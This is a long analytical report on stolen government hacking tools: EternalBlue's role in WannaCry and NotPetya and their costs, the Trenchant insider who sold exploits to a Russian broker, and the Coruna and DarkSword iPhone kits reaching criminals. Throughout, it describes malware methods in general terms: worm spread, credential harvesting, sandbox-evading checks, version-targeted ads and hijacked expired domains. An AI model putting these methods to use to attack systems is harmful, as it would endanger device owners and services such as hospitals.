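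## May and June 2017: WannaCry, NotPetya and the damage that followed

Two worms spread around the world within eleven weeks of the Shadow Brokers' release of the NSA's Windows tools. WannaCry appeared on 12 May 2017 and locked people's files for ransom. NotPetya followed on 27 June, starting in Ukraine, and destroyed data while displaying a fake ransom demand. Both used EternalBlue, the most dangerous exploit in the release, but WannaCry depended on it much more. The release therefore probably accounts for nearly all of the harm from WannaCry and a smaller part of the harm from NotPetya.

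### How EternalBlue made a worm possible

EternalBlue exploited a flaw in an old version of SMB, the protocol Windows computers use to share files over a network. An attacker who sent certain malformed messages could run a program on the receiving computer without a password. Unlike Hacking Team's Flash exploits, EternalBlue did not need the victim to open anything.

A programmer can automate such an attack by writing a worm, so that nobody has to choose the victims. The worm takes over one computer, searches from there for others with the same flaw, and copies itself to each one it finds, and every new copy does the same. If every infected computer infected two more each hour, one infection would become three after an hour and about 59,000 after ten. A real worm slows down as it runs out of computers to infect.

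EternalBlue worked only on computers that lacked Microsoft's March patch and that the attacker could reach over a network. Firewalls usually block SMB messages from the internet. But computers inside an organisation need SMB to share files, so a worm that got into one of them could attack hundreds of others.

### Counting the DoublePulsar infections

Attackers were using the tools well before WannaCry. DoublePulsar, the implant that EternalBlue loaded, sends a distinctive reply to a certain network message. Luke Jennings of the security company Countercept wrote a script that sent the message, and researchers used it to search the internet for infected computers.

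The security company Below0Day found 30,626 DoublePulsar implants on 18 April, four days after the release, and 56,586 on 21 April, according to r00t's *DoublePulsar Global Implants*. Other researchers found far more. SC Media's *DoublePulsar malware spreading rapidly in the wild following Shadow Brokers dump* also gives counts from the data company BinaryEdge and from Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group.

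| Date in 2017 | Who counted | Computers with DoublePulsar | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 April | Below0Day | 30,626 | r00t |
| 21 April | Below0Day | 56,586 | r00t |
| 21 April | BinaryEdge | 106,410 | SC Media |
| 23 April | Dan Tentler | about 143,000 | SC Media |
| 24 April | BinaryEdge | 183,107 | SC Media |
| 26 April | BinaryEdge | more than 344,000 | r00t |

Two of these scans, run on the same day, produced counts that differed by a factor of almost two. Help Net Security's *Tens of thousands Windows systems implanted with NSA’s DoublePulsar* suggests that the counts varied because restarting a computer removes the implant. If so, each scan missed computers that had been infected and then restarted. Some people suspected that the script was reporting infections that did not exist, but Tentler denied this. Microsoft said it doubted the reports.

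Both companies that scanned repeatedly saw their counts rise by more than 70 percent within days, so the growth is more reliable than any single total. More than a third of the infected computers in BinaryEdge's 24 April count were in the United States. CyberScoop reported that experts expected attackers to keep using the leaked tools for as long as a decade.

It is unclear what the attackers did with most of these computers. The NSA probably did not infect these tens of thousands of machines, since everyone could now detect the implant. More likely, criminals and curious amateurs were trying out the new tools. SC Media cites a security firm's report that members of criminal forums were swapping the tools and posting tutorials, some of them written by security researchers.

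### WannaCry

WannaCry was ransomware, malware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. The first infection seems to have occurred in Asia on the morning of 12 May. It more likely got in through computers that accepted SMB messages from the internet than through the deceptive emails that early reports blamed. It spread as a worm, with each infected computer attacking others on the same network and at random internet addresses. Within a day it had infected more than 230,000 computers in over 150 countries, and later estimates exceed 300,000.

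Kaspersky found that about 98 percent of the computers affected by WannaCry ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported and had patched in March. Windows XP, an older system that no longer received free patches, accounted for less than 0.1 percent, though many people blamed it. When the security company Kryptos Logic tried to infect XP machines with the worm, the machines usually crashed before the worm could encrypt anything.

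A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, stopped the first wave about seven hours after it began. He noticed that WannaCry tried to contact a long, meaningless web address before encrypting any files. Nobody owned the address, so he registered it to track the infections. New copies of the worm then got an answer and shut down, so the address worked as a kill switch. The purpose of this check is uncertain, but the programmers may have wanted WannaCry to stay inactive on researchers' test systems, which often simulate an answer from any web address.

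The kill switch gave computer owners time to install the patch, particularly in North America and Asia, where the worm had spread less, but it could not restore files that WannaCry had already encrypted. Versions with new addresses appeared on 14 and 15 May, and researchers registered those too. A few days later, other hackers tried to knock Hutchins's site offline by flooding it with traffic, which would have let the original worm resume spreading. A version without a kill switch also appeared, but by then there were few new infections.

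#### A small ransom and a North Korean suspect

The attackers demanded $300 in bitcoin, rising to $600 after three days. By 14 June they had received 327 payments worth about $130,000, roughly one payment for every thousand infected computers. They used only three bitcoin addresses for all their victims, which made it hard to tell who had paid. Experts advised against paying because there were no reports of anyone getting their files back.

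Suspicion soon fell on North Korea. Kaspersky and Symantec, another security company, found that WannaCry shared code with earlier malware from the Lazarus Group, hackers whom investigators had linked to North Korea and to the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. Someone else could have copied that code, perhaps to mislead investigators. The FBI also found traces of Korean fonts and the Korean time zone in the ransom message files, though a careful attacker could have faked these traces.

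The American and British governments formally blamed North Korea for WannaCry in December 2017, and US prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, the next year. North Korea denied involvement. No court has tested the evidence at trial, but several independent clues point to North Korea. If the attribution is right, a government short of foreign currency caused enormous disruption but collected less in ransom than the price of a modest house.

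### The English health service

WannaCry caused some of its best-documented harm at the National Health Service (NHS), although it was not aimed there. The attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services, according to *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, which examines British public spending. WannaCry locked devices at 34 of these trusts. The other 46 were disrupted mostly because they shut down systems as a precaution or shared systems with an infected trust. The worm also infected 595 general practitioners' surgeries.

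Staff could not open patient records or send test results, and some switched to pen and paper. Hospitals could not use scanners and laboratory equipment because the worm had locked the machines or staff had disconnected them as a precaution. Five hospitals had to send some emergency patients elsewhere. Doctors and managers shared information over WhatsApp because email was down.

The NHS counted 6,912 cancelled appointments in the week of the WannaCry attack. The count left out repeat visits, so officials used the usual ratio of repeat to first appointments to estimate a total of 19,494. At least 139 of the affected patients had urgent referrals for possible cancer. The National Audit Office found no reported cases of harm to patients, but nobody had systematically followed up patients whose care was delayed.

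*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) uses hospital records to compare infected and uninfected trusts before, during and after the attack. Admissions at infected hospitals fell by about 6 percent in the week of the attack, with planned admissions falling by 9 percent and emergency admissions by 4 percent. The infected trusts also cancelled about 13,500 outpatient appointments. But activity across all trusts did not fall significantly, partly because other hospitals took in patients.

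The researchers found no increase in deaths in emergency departments. This is somewhat reassuring, but the test is crude because it would miss patients who died later or on other wards, and those whose illness got worse while they waited.

#### What it cost the NHS

The most widely quoted figure for what WannaCry cost the NHS is £92 million, from the UK government's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care*. The total is made up of about £19 million for lost patient care, £0.5 million for computer support during the attack and £72 million for support afterwards. These are estimates, because the government did not collect the costs as they arose. It assumed that the attack had disrupted 1 percent of care for a week, and it estimated the cost of technical work from each organisation's size and how badly it was disrupted.

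Ghafur and colleagues estimated that infected trusts lost activity worth only £5.9 million (95 percent confidence interval £3.6 million to £8.2 million). Their figure is better evidence for those trusts because it uses recorded admissions and appointments, but it excludes general practitioners, the 46 trusts that WannaCry disrupted without infecting, and all computer repairs.

Most of the £92 million is therefore an estimate of repair costs that nobody has checked against invoices. The amount is at least plausible, since £72 million split among only the 80 affected trusts would be an average of £0.9 million each. Barts Health, one of the largest, put its own cost at about £4.8 million, including lost income.

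### WannaCry without the leak

The best evidence of how much harm EternalBlue added is an earlier version of WannaCry without it. Symantec reported that attackers used this version against a few organisations between February and April 2017. It was nearly the same as the later version, but it spread through a victim's network with stolen passwords. In February it infected more than 100 computers at one organisation and spread no further. The version with EternalBlue reached at least 200,000 computers.

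This comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because the attackers may have been testing the first version on a few targets before a larger attack. But passwords stolen from one company rarely give access to computers at another, so the earlier version could not have spread between thousands of unconnected organisations without something like EternalBlue.

The attackers could also have got an exploit from another source. A skilled programmer can compare a patched program with the old version, find the flaw that the patch removed and write an exploit for it. In Ablon and Bogart's study, writing an exploit typically took about three weeks, and WannaCry appeared 59 days after Microsoft's patch. But the attackers were still relying on stolen passwords in late March and April, which suggests they had no such exploit ready. The Shadow Brokers gave them one that the NSA had already made reliable.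 On 9 May, three days before the outbreak, the security company RiskSense also published a version of the exploit for security testing.

Without the leak, somebody would probably have published a similar exploit eventually, but by then more owners would have installed the patch and the attackers might have lost interest. A reasonable guess is that at least nine tenths of WannaCry's damage would not have happened in 2017 without the leak. Some ransomware would still have hit the NHS. In October 2016, when only a small circle had EternalBlue, an attack on the Northern Lincolnshire and Goole trust had forced it to cancel 2,800 appointments.

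WannaCry's worldwide cost is harder to estimate. Published figures range from hundreds of millions of dollars to $8 billion, and the larger ones rely on assumptions about how much an hour of lost work costs. Even the lowest figure would mean that publishing the tools caused damage worth thousands of times the ransom collected.

### NotPetya

NotPetya got into most of its victims' networks through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that companies in Ukraine used to file their taxes. Attackers had added a backdoor, a hidden way in, to the program, and on 27 June they used it to install NotPetya on customers' computers. The Windows patch could not keep the malware out because it arrived through software the companies already trusted. The victims included the Ukrainian offices of multinational companies, and from there NotPetya spread through their internal networks to other countries.

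NotPetya spread in two main ways. It attacked unpatched computers with EternalBlue and EternalRomance, another exploit from the April release. It also used a technique from Mimikatz, a tool already popular with hackers, to search an infected computer's memory for the passwords of people who had logged in. If one of those people was a network administrator, NotPetya could use their password to log in to other computers, including fully patched ones.

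NotPetya resembled Petya, a criminal ransomware program from 2016, and displayed a similar demand for bitcoin. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, explain that NotPetya's makers had not designed it to keep track of the decryption codes. They could not have restored the files of victims who paid, so the ransom demand was a disguise for sabotage.

The British and American governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over NotPetya and other attacks. Russia has denied responsibility. The attackers spread NotPetya through a Ukrainian tax program, which fits the charge, as do Russia's earlier cyberattacks on Ukraine, including those on its power grid.

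#### What companies lost

Crosignani and colleagues searched company filings and more than 4,500 news articles for firms that NotPetya had hit. They identified eight listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia for which they could also find data on customers and suppliers.

| Company | Reported cost | Main disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | $670 million | Drug manufacturing, research and sales stopped, and some vaccine orders went unfilled |
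| FedEx | $400 million | Its European subsidiary, TNT Express, was still handling some work manually six weeks later |
| Maersk | $300 million | Computers and gates at port terminals stopped working |
| Mondelez | $180 million | The food company's deliveries were disrupted |
| Reckitt Benckiser | $117 million | Production, shipping and invoicing stopped at several sites |
| Nuance | $92 million | Hospitals lost a dictation and transcription service |
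| Beiersdorf | $43 million | Various sites lost email for days |
| WPP | $15 million | Damage was limited because its systems were not fully connected |

Maersk, a Danish shipping company, reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. It could restore its networks partly because a power cut had taken its office in Ghana offline during the attack, according to MLex. In the meantime, Maersk employees handled most of its usual shipping volume by hand.

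The eight companies' losses add up to about $1.8 billion. This total leaves out Ukrainian victims, private companies and public bodies such as hospitals. It also leaves out some listed firms, including the French building materials company Saint-Gobain, because the researchers lacked data about those firms' customers.

#### The $10 billion estimate

News reports and books often say that NotPetya caused $10 billion in damage. The journalist Andy Greenberg popularized the figure in a 2018 *Wired* article. He attributed it to a White House assessment and said that Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, had confirmed it.

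The White House did not publish a method, so outsiders cannot tell which victims and losses it counted. Bossert was in a good position to know the official estimate, but the estimate could still be wrong, so it is best treated as an informed guess at the scale of the damage. Adding up the known company losses gives a more reliable minimum.

#### Losses passed on to customers

Crosignani and colleagues also studied companies that NotPetya never infected but that relied on companies it did. They identified 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight firms and compared the change in their profits after the attack with the change at similar companies that had no such connection.

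Economists call this method difference-in-differences. In simplified form, the researchers estimated

profit = firm effect + peer-group effect for that year + β × (affected and after the attack) + error.

Profit here means earnings before interest and taxes as a share of a company's assets. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between companies. The peer-group effect accounts for anything that affected companies of similar size in the same country and industry in a given year. β is the extra change in profit at the affected companies compared with their peers. For example, if their profits fell from 6 to 4 percent of assets while their peers' fell from 6 to 5.3 percent, β would be −1.3 percentage points.

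The study found the same result for customers. The drop equalled about a quarter of the typical company's profit, and the researchers conservatively estimated the total at $7.3 billion, four times what the eight companies had lost. Customers with only a few suppliers in the same industry suffered most, while those with five or more showed no drop. Many affected customers borrowed from banks to get through the disruption, and they were more likely than other firms to find new suppliers afterwards. The researchers found no significant losses among the eight companies' suppliers or among their customers' own customers.

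The design has two strengths. The attackers did not pick these customers, whose only connection to NotPetya was doing business with, say, Maersk instead of another shipping line, and the customers' profits had moved in line with those of their peers before the attack. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The study's standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points, so the true loss could be a small fraction of $7.3 billion or nearly double it. The estimate also covers all of 2017 and 2018, although the stoppage lasted only three or four weeks at many of the infected firms.

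The estimate of customer losses has also changed, from $15 billion in an MLex report, apparently based on an earlier draft, to $7.3 billion in the 2021 revision. *Pirates without borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023), the version published in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, still reports the fourfold result. A customer's lost profit is also not always a loss to the world economy, since a rival may have made the sale instead. The sum of $1.8 billion and $7.3 billion, nearly $10 billion, therefore does not confirm the White House estimate, which may cover quite different things.

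### NotPetya without the leak

The GRU could have done much of NotPetya's damage without the NSA's exploits. It had already got into thousands of companies through M.E.Doc, and NotPetya could use stolen passwords to spread within a network even if every computer had the patch. On the day it released NotPetya, the GRU could instead have released a version that used only stolen passwords.

The exploits still made NotPetya worse. A computer infected through M.E.Doc might not hold an administrator's password, but EternalBlue let the malware spread from there to any unpatched computer nearby, and one of those might have the password it needed. Crosignani and colleagues write that the malware's ability to spread so easily without human help depended on EternalBlue. Their own account of the stolen passwords suggests that this overstates the exploit's role, though the exploit and the passwords did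 reinforce each other.

The GRU may also have had another way to get the exploits. If Russian intelligence was behind the Shadow Brokers, NotPetya's developers might have received the tools from colleagues, and publication would have helped them only by hiding where the tools came from. A Chinese group had been using some of the NSA's tools before the release, so public download was not the only possible source. But there is no firm public evidence that the GRU had EternalBlue before April 2017.

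Measuring the exploits' contribution would require records from many infected networks showing how NotPetya reached each computer, and no such collection is public. A rough guess is that publication added between a tenth and a half of the damage, or $1 billion to $5 billion of the White House's $10 billion figure. The range is wide because a single unpatched computer could sometimes determine whether a company lost one office or its whole network.

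### Who was responsible

Responsibility for these outbreaks is hard to split into percentages. Any one of several groups could have prevented most of WannaCry, so one group's failure does not excuse another's.

The attackers deserve the most blame, because they chose to release the worms. The NotPetya attackers meant to destroy data. They may have intended to hurt only Ukraine, but they spread the malware through a tax program that foreign companies also had to install, and they included no reliable way to keep it inside the country. The WannaCry attackers wanted money and released a program they could not control, which also locked hospital equipment.

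The Shadow Brokers' release gave WannaCry's developers the exploit they had lacked. The group had no reason to believe that everyone had installed Microsoft's patch for the flaw, though it is a partial defence that the patch came out a month before the release and any owner could have installed it. The group bears much less responsibility for NotPetya, whose developers had another way to spread it and may not have needed the public release.

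Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, compared the leak to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military. Critics of the NSA also complain that the agency knew about the SMB flaw for more than five years and did not tell Microsoft. Earlier disclosure would have given computer owners years to install the patch, and many would have replaced their old machines in that time. The NSA's defenders can reply that a government needs some secret flaws to spy on its adversaries, and that requiring immediate disclosure would end that kind of spying.

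The other complaint, that the NSA failed to protect its tools, is harder to answer. Even someone who thinks the agency was right to keep EternalBlue can expect it to guard the exploit well and to warn Microsoft quickly after losing it. The agency did warn Microsoft before the public release, but it is unclear whether it did so as soon as it should have.

Critics also faulted Microsoft for having sold the flawed software. The company had prepared a patch for Windows XP in February but at first gave it only to customers who paid for extended support. It made the patch free the day after WannaCry struck. The delay probably made little difference to the outbreak, because few of the infected computers ran XP.

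Owners of unpatched computers had two months to protect themselves from WannaCry. The NHS's central technology agency sent alerts about the patch on 17 March and 28 April. It told the National Audit Office that every infected organisation could have protected itself with "relatively simple action", either installing the patch or managing its firewalls better. The agency had inspected the security of 88 trusts before the attack and none had passed, but it had no power to make them improve.

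Patching is harder for a hospital than for a person at home. Some scanners contained Windows XP, and only the manufacturer could update them. Companies also delay patches because an update may stop other software from working. These difficulties are reasons to plan carefully and isolate old machines, but they don't explain why so many ordinary Windows 7 computers lacked the patch in May. It is harder to blame owners for NotPetya, which could enter through trusted software and then spread to patched machines. The people who suffered most from owners' neglect, such as patients with cancelled appointments, had no say in whether the machines were patched.

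### Baltimore and the later use of EternalBlue

EternalBlue became so notorious that people sometimes blamed it for attacks that did not use it. In May 2019, ransomware froze thousands of city government computers in Baltimore, shutting down email and disrupting property sales, water bills and health alerts. On 25 May the *New York Times* reported that EternalBlue had been a key component of the attack.

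But Joe Stewart, a malware analyst, soon examined a sample of RobbinHood, the ransomware involved, and found no sign of EternalBlue. The attackers could still have used the exploit separately to move around the network. However, Nicole Perlroth, one of the two reporters on the story, acknowledged in a 2021 book that EternalBlue had not been responsible, though she criticised people for dwelling on what she saw as a technical detail.

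If the attackers did not use EternalBlue, the Shadow Brokers' release caused none of Baltimore's losses. If they did use it, the city was running computers without a patch that was more than two years old. The security consultant Rob Graham argued that the organisation would be at fault in such a case, not the exploit. Unpatched computers are also weak evidence that attackers used EternalBlue, since an intruder on a badly maintained network usually has many other ways to spread. To establish that they used it, an investigator needs to find the exploit's code, or traces of its use, on the victim's machines.

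The evidence for other late cases is better. In August 2018 a variant of WannaCry spread to 10,000 machines at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which had to shut several factories temporarily. By then researchers had adapted several of the leaked exploits to work on more versions of Windows and added them to Metasploit, a free toolkit for security testing that criminals also use. In 2021 the security company Guardicore described a worm called Indexsinas that was still using EternalBlue and DoublePulsar to break into computers and make them mine cryptocurrency for the attackers.

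## 2018 to 2026: later thefts that were sold, reused or published

The three big thefts became famous because somebody published the files, but others have obtained state tools and kept quiet about it. In 2019 Symantec reported that Buckeye, a Chinese espionage group, had been using some of the NSA's tools before the Shadow Brokers released them.

Symantec thought Buckeye might have captured the tools from network traffic rather than stolen them. An attacker has to send an exploit to the target's computer to use it, so a target who records network traffic can end up with a copy. A captured copy is usually less useful than a stolen one because it comes without the source code, the instructions or any exploits the attacker did not use in that attack. But the owner cannot prevent capture by guarding its files better, and can only use the tool less often or disguise it.

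### Peter Williams and Operation Zero

Peter Williams stole hacking tools from his employer, Trenchant, and sold them privately, whereas the Shadow Brokers had tried and failed to sell theirs publicly. Trenchant makes exploits for the US government and its allies. The American defence contractor L3Harris formed it in 2018 from two Australian firms, one of which had made the tool the FBI used in 2016 to unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone. Williams had earlier worked for Australia's equivalent of the NSA, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*.

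Trenchant kept its code on an air-gapped network, one with no connection to the internet, but Williams had "super user" access to everything on it. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer* reports that he copied code onto a portable drive at the company's offices in Washington and Sydney. He then moved it to his own computer and removed anything that pointed to him or to Trenchant.

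In April 2022 Williams opened an anonymous email account under the name John Taylor and wrote to Operation Zero, a Russian broker that buys and resells exploits. They agreed on about $240,000 for the first tool. Over the next three years he signed a separate contract for each of eight tools, always as John Taylor. The largest, from December 2023, was for $2 million. That was consistent with the price list the broker had published that September, which offered up to $20 million for some phone exploits.

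The contracts dealt with several of the problems that had put buyers off the Shadow Brokers. Operation Zero generally made the first payment only after it had tested the code, so it did not need to rely on Williams's reputation. Further payments depended on the exploit continuing to work. If a patch disabled it, Williams could supply a new version because, unlike a thief who had copied the files once and left, he still had access to the company that maintained it. One contract paid him $10,000 a month for at least three months of support.

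Secrecy also helped, because Trenchant learned of the loss only in October 2024, two and a half years after the first sale, and for most of that time had no reason to warn anyone or withdraw the tools. Williams would have lost money by publishing them, since the payments for their continued performance would have stopped once the software's makers released patches.

Neither Williams nor his Russian buyer, Operation Zero, could guarantee that the code would stay exclusive. At some point Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to Operation Zero. He then sold Operation Zero at least one more tool.

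#### How the FBI caught him

The theft came to light in October 2024, when the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its code. The company opened an internal inquiry and had the person running it report to Williams, whom it had just promoted to general manager. In February 2025 Williams told a developer by video call that the company was suspending him. Trenchant later fired the developer, who heard from colleagues that it suspected him of stealing Chrome exploits. He denied this and said he had worked only on iPhones.

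Williams signed his last contract, for $500,000, in June 2025, while the FBI was investigating. He sent the code days before his first interview with FBI agents on 2 July. When they asked how someone might have taken the files, he described the method he had used. At a second interview in August, the agents showed him his contracts and payment receipts, and he confessed.

He pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Prosecutors had asked for nine years. The contracts promised him more than $4 million, but he collected about $1.3 million. The court ordered him to forfeit that amount, along with a house, watches and jewellery.

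Williams admitted that he had cost Trenchant $35 million. The figure seems to have come from his own estimate, in an FBI interview, of what two of the eight tools were worth. Outsiders cannot check it, because the court heard the company's evidence in private. If it is roughly right, he received less than 4% of what his employer lost.

#### His account of his motives

In a letter to the court, Williams wrote that he had been suffering from anxiety, burnout and years of depression, and was in financial difficulty when he decided to sell the exploits. His wife and brother described the strain on him of a demanding job and of being the family's only earner. Williams accepted that his mental state had not caused the crimes but said it had impaired his judgement. His lawyer said Williams had sold only the tools he thought "least likely to create harm".

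Prosecutors replied that Trenchant had paid him more than $2.25 million over the same three years. They blamed any money troubles on his luxury spending, and listed more than $718,000 spent on holidays, a Porsche and the deposit on a $1.5 million house. They said he chose Operation Zero because it paid the most.

Greed explains Williams's conduct better than stress does. Stress might explain one bad decision, but he negotiated eight contracts over three years and kept selling after he knew the FBI was looking for the thief. Nobody has suggested that he had a political aim. He may have chosen the less harmful tools, as he claims, but he couldn't control how the buyer used them.

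The lawyer also argued that prosecutors had no evidence Williams knew or intended that the exploits would reach the Russian government. This is unconvincing as a defence of his judgement, because the broker publicly advertised the Russian government as a customer, according to the Department of Justice.

#### Where the tools went

On the day of the sentencing, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Operation Zero and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk. It said the firm had resold some of Williams's tools to "at least one unauthorized user", whom it did not name. It also sanctioned several associates, including Oleg Kucherov, a suspected member of Trickbot, a criminal gang behind ransomware attacks on American hospitals and government agencies. The Treasury said Kucherov had given Zelenyuk material help, but did not claim that Trickbot had received Williams's tools. Still, if the allegation is right,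 there was only one intermediary between a maker of Western state tools and a large criminal gang.

### Coruna passes from spies to criminals

The same thing happened in 2025 to an iPhone exploit kit called Coruna. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes 23 exploits arranged in five complete chains, each able to take over an iPhone that visited a malicious web page. Together the chains covered every version of iOS, the iPhone's operating system, from September 2019 to December 2023. The kit used exploits that suited each phone, and stopped if Lockdown Mode, Apple's optional high-security setting, was on.

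Google first captured parts of Coruna in February 2025, when a customer of an unnamed surveillance company was using it. That summer Google found the same code hidden in many hacked Ukrainian websites, including those of local shops. A suspected Russian espionage group had put it there and used it only against selected iPhone users in a particular area. By the end of the year the kit was on a very large number of fake Chinese websites, mostly about finance. One imitated a cryptocurrency exchange and urged visitors to come back on an iPhone. The criminals who ran these sites used the kit against any visitor with a vulnerable iPhone, regardless of location.

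The criminals used the same exploits as the spies but installed different malware, which searched photographs and notes for bank details and recovery phrases, the lists of words that restore access to a cryptocurrency wallet. The malware also had modules for stealing from 18 wallet apps.

In January 2024, Apple patched the newest browser flaw that the Coruna kit exploited, more than a year before Google first saw the kit. Everyone in this sequence was therefore attacking phones whose owners had not updated them. That made the kit less useful to spies than to criminals, and its earlier holders may have sold it for that reason.

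It is unclear how Coruna changed hands. Google thinks its spread points to an active market in "second hand" zero-day exploits. The criminals more likely got the kit from a private supplier than by copying it from the Ukrainian websites. They accidentally put a debug version online, in which the exploits were unscrambled and still carried their internal names. Someone copying the kit from a live attack would not normally get this developers' version.

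#### Who made it

Google did not name Coruna's maker. It said only that the code contained detailed comments in native English and some unpublished techniques.

iVerify, a company that sells phone security software, went further. iVerify's *Coruna Exploit* (2026) calls the kit almost certainly the work of a state, "very likely the United States", which somebody then leaked or stole and resold. The company was not consistent about how sure it was. A summary at the top of the same document states American authorship as a fact, while a press release issued that day by iVerify (2026) claims only "some evidence" for it. The evidence it has described is mostly resemblance. Its co-founder Rocky Cole told *Wired* that the kit had the hallmarks of modules that others had publicly attributed to the US government, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*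 (2026).

Kaspersky found a more specific clue by comparing Coruna with Operation Triangulation, a campaign it had discovered in 2023 that spied on iPhones in Kaspersky's own offices. Coruna used two of the same flaws. This proved little by itself, because the details had been public for years and other researchers had written their own exploits for them. But Kaspersky's *Coruna* reports that one of the kit's exploits was an updated version of the one used in Triangulation. Four others were built from the same source code, and two of those were written after Kaspersky had exposed the campaign. Whoever wrote Coruna had therefore probably worked on Triangulation or been given its source code.

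Kaspersky did not say who that was. The Russian government blamed the NSA for Triangulation, and the United States has neither confirmed nor denied this, according to PC Gamer's *Government iPhone hacking tools may have fallen into the hands of cyber*. A hostile government's accusation is weak evidence, though it agrees with iVerify's view.

The most direct claim about Coruna's origin comes from two former L3Harris employees, who told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed it at least in part, according to Schneier on Security. They could know this, but they spoke anonymously. If they are right, the descriptions of Coruna as a state tool and as a commercial product could both be correct, since Trenchant is a private company that works for governments.

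#### Did Williams sell it?

Nobody has established that Williams sold Coruna, but it is understandable that people suspect it. He sold Trenchant's tools to a Russian broker from 2022 to 2025. The broker wanted phone exploits and sold to the Russian government, among other customers, and suspected Russian spies were using Coruna by the summer of 2025.

But prosecutors have never said what Williams's tools attacked. The court papers list them only as Items 1 to 8, and Zero Day notes that it is not known whether any of them worked on iPhones. The number of items doesn't show what they were, because Trenchant sold both single components and complete tools. In addition, the first known user of Coruna was a surveillance company's customer, not a Russian agency, so the kit may have got out another way, such as through a sale by an authorised customer. The court has sealed the statements that contain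 the missing details.

### DarkSword goes from live attacks to GitHub

Two weeks after the reports on Coruna, researchers described a second iPhone kit, DarkSword. It used six flaws to take over phones running iOS 18.4 to 18.7, versions released in 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) identified several separate users, including the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna. The table shows who had each kit, and when, according to Google's two reports.

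| First seen | Kit | User | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Coruna | Customer of an unnamed surveillance company | Not stated |
| Summer 2025 | Coruna | Suspected Russian spies | Visitors to hacked Ukrainian websites |
| End of 2025 | Coruna | Criminals operating from China | Visitors to fake finance websites |
| Early November 2025 | DarkSword | An unidentified group | Saudi users, through a fake Snapchat page |
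| Late November 2025 | DarkSword | The Turkish surveillance company PARS Defense | People in Turkey |
| December 2025 | DarkSword | The same suspected Russian spies | Visitors to hacked Ukrainian websites |
| January 2026 | DarkSword | Another customer of PARS Defense | People in Malaysia |

These users had adapted the same basic code to their own needs, which suggests that they all got it from one developer, directly or through brokers. Google did not identify that developer, and there is no public evidence that DarkSword began as a stolen tool. It may have been a product with several customers, but what happened to it next makes it relevant here.

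Within a week of the researchers' reports, somebody put a newer version of DarkSword on GitHub, a code-sharing website, according to Help Net Security's *An Instagram ad was all it took* (2026). Anyone could then download and adapt it.

#### Who could have copied it

The person who posted DarkSword may not have needed to break into anything. The whole kit is written in JavaScript, the language web pages use to run programs in a visitor's browser. Websites deliver JavaScript as text, so anyone who gets the attacker's server to send the files can save and read them. PARS Defense made this harder by encrypting the exploits on their way to each phone and scrambling some of the code.

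iVerify (2026) found that the Russian group, by contrast, had left the full code unscrambled, unprotected and easy to reach. The group also did not seem to understand all of it. A Russian comment beside one line was, in effect, a note to set a value in case it was still needed. The instructions for the exploits were in English, so iVerify concluded that the group had probably got the exploits from somebody else.

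The people who could have copied the kit therefore included the owners of the hacked Ukrainian websites, rival hackers, security researchers and anyone else who followed the links. A customer or employee of the developer could also have posted it. The published reports are a less likely source, since Google printed only fragments of the surrounding code and described the exploits in words. But readers could learn from the reports what to look for. When Google described Coruna, some of the attackers' links were still working, and Kaspersky used them to collect every component of that kit, as a criminal could also have done.

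iVerify offered three explanations for the Russian group's carelessness. The group might not have feared detection, it might have had so many iPhone exploits that losing one did not matter, or it might not have known what the kit was worth. Any of these would make a second-hand buyer a poor guardian of an exploit. The developer of a tool has spent years and a great deal of money on it, while somebody who bought it cheaply, or as one of several, loses much less when it becomes public.

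By the time DarkSword appeared on GitHub, Apple had fixed all six flaws. Google had reported them in late 2025, and the last patch came with iOS 26.3. As with EternalBlue, publication endangered mainly people who had not installed an update. iVerify estimated that up to 270 million devices were still running iOS versions that DarkSword could attack.

#### What criminals did with the kits

Criminals began to spread DarkSword through advertising. In one case, an exploit started running as soon as an advertisement loaded while the phone's owner was scrolling through Instagram. Parker (2026), in *Half-Click Attacks*, says the likely aim was to steal cryptocurrency. He explains that advertising platforms let buyers target ads by device and software version, so an attacker can pay to reach only the phones on which the exploit will work. The phone's owner later clicked a link that delivered another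 version of DarkSword, apparently from a different group.

Other criminals exploited forgotten web addresses. Online shops often load small programs from outside companies, for example to count visitors. When one such company let its web address expire, an operation called DeadTag bought it, and shops that had never removed the old link began loading DeadTag's code. The code sent some shoppers to other sites, including a fake cryptocurrency exchange that launched DarkSword if the visitor had a vulnerable iPhone. A separate group paid DeadTag to send it visitors and attacked them with both DarkSword and Coruna.

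DeadTag controlled more than 660 re-registered addresses, and thousands of websites loaded its code. Those sites received an estimated 135 million visits a month. The researchers did not report how many phones were infected, but the number must be far smaller, because most visitors would not have had an iPhone with the right software and DeadTag redirected only some visitors.

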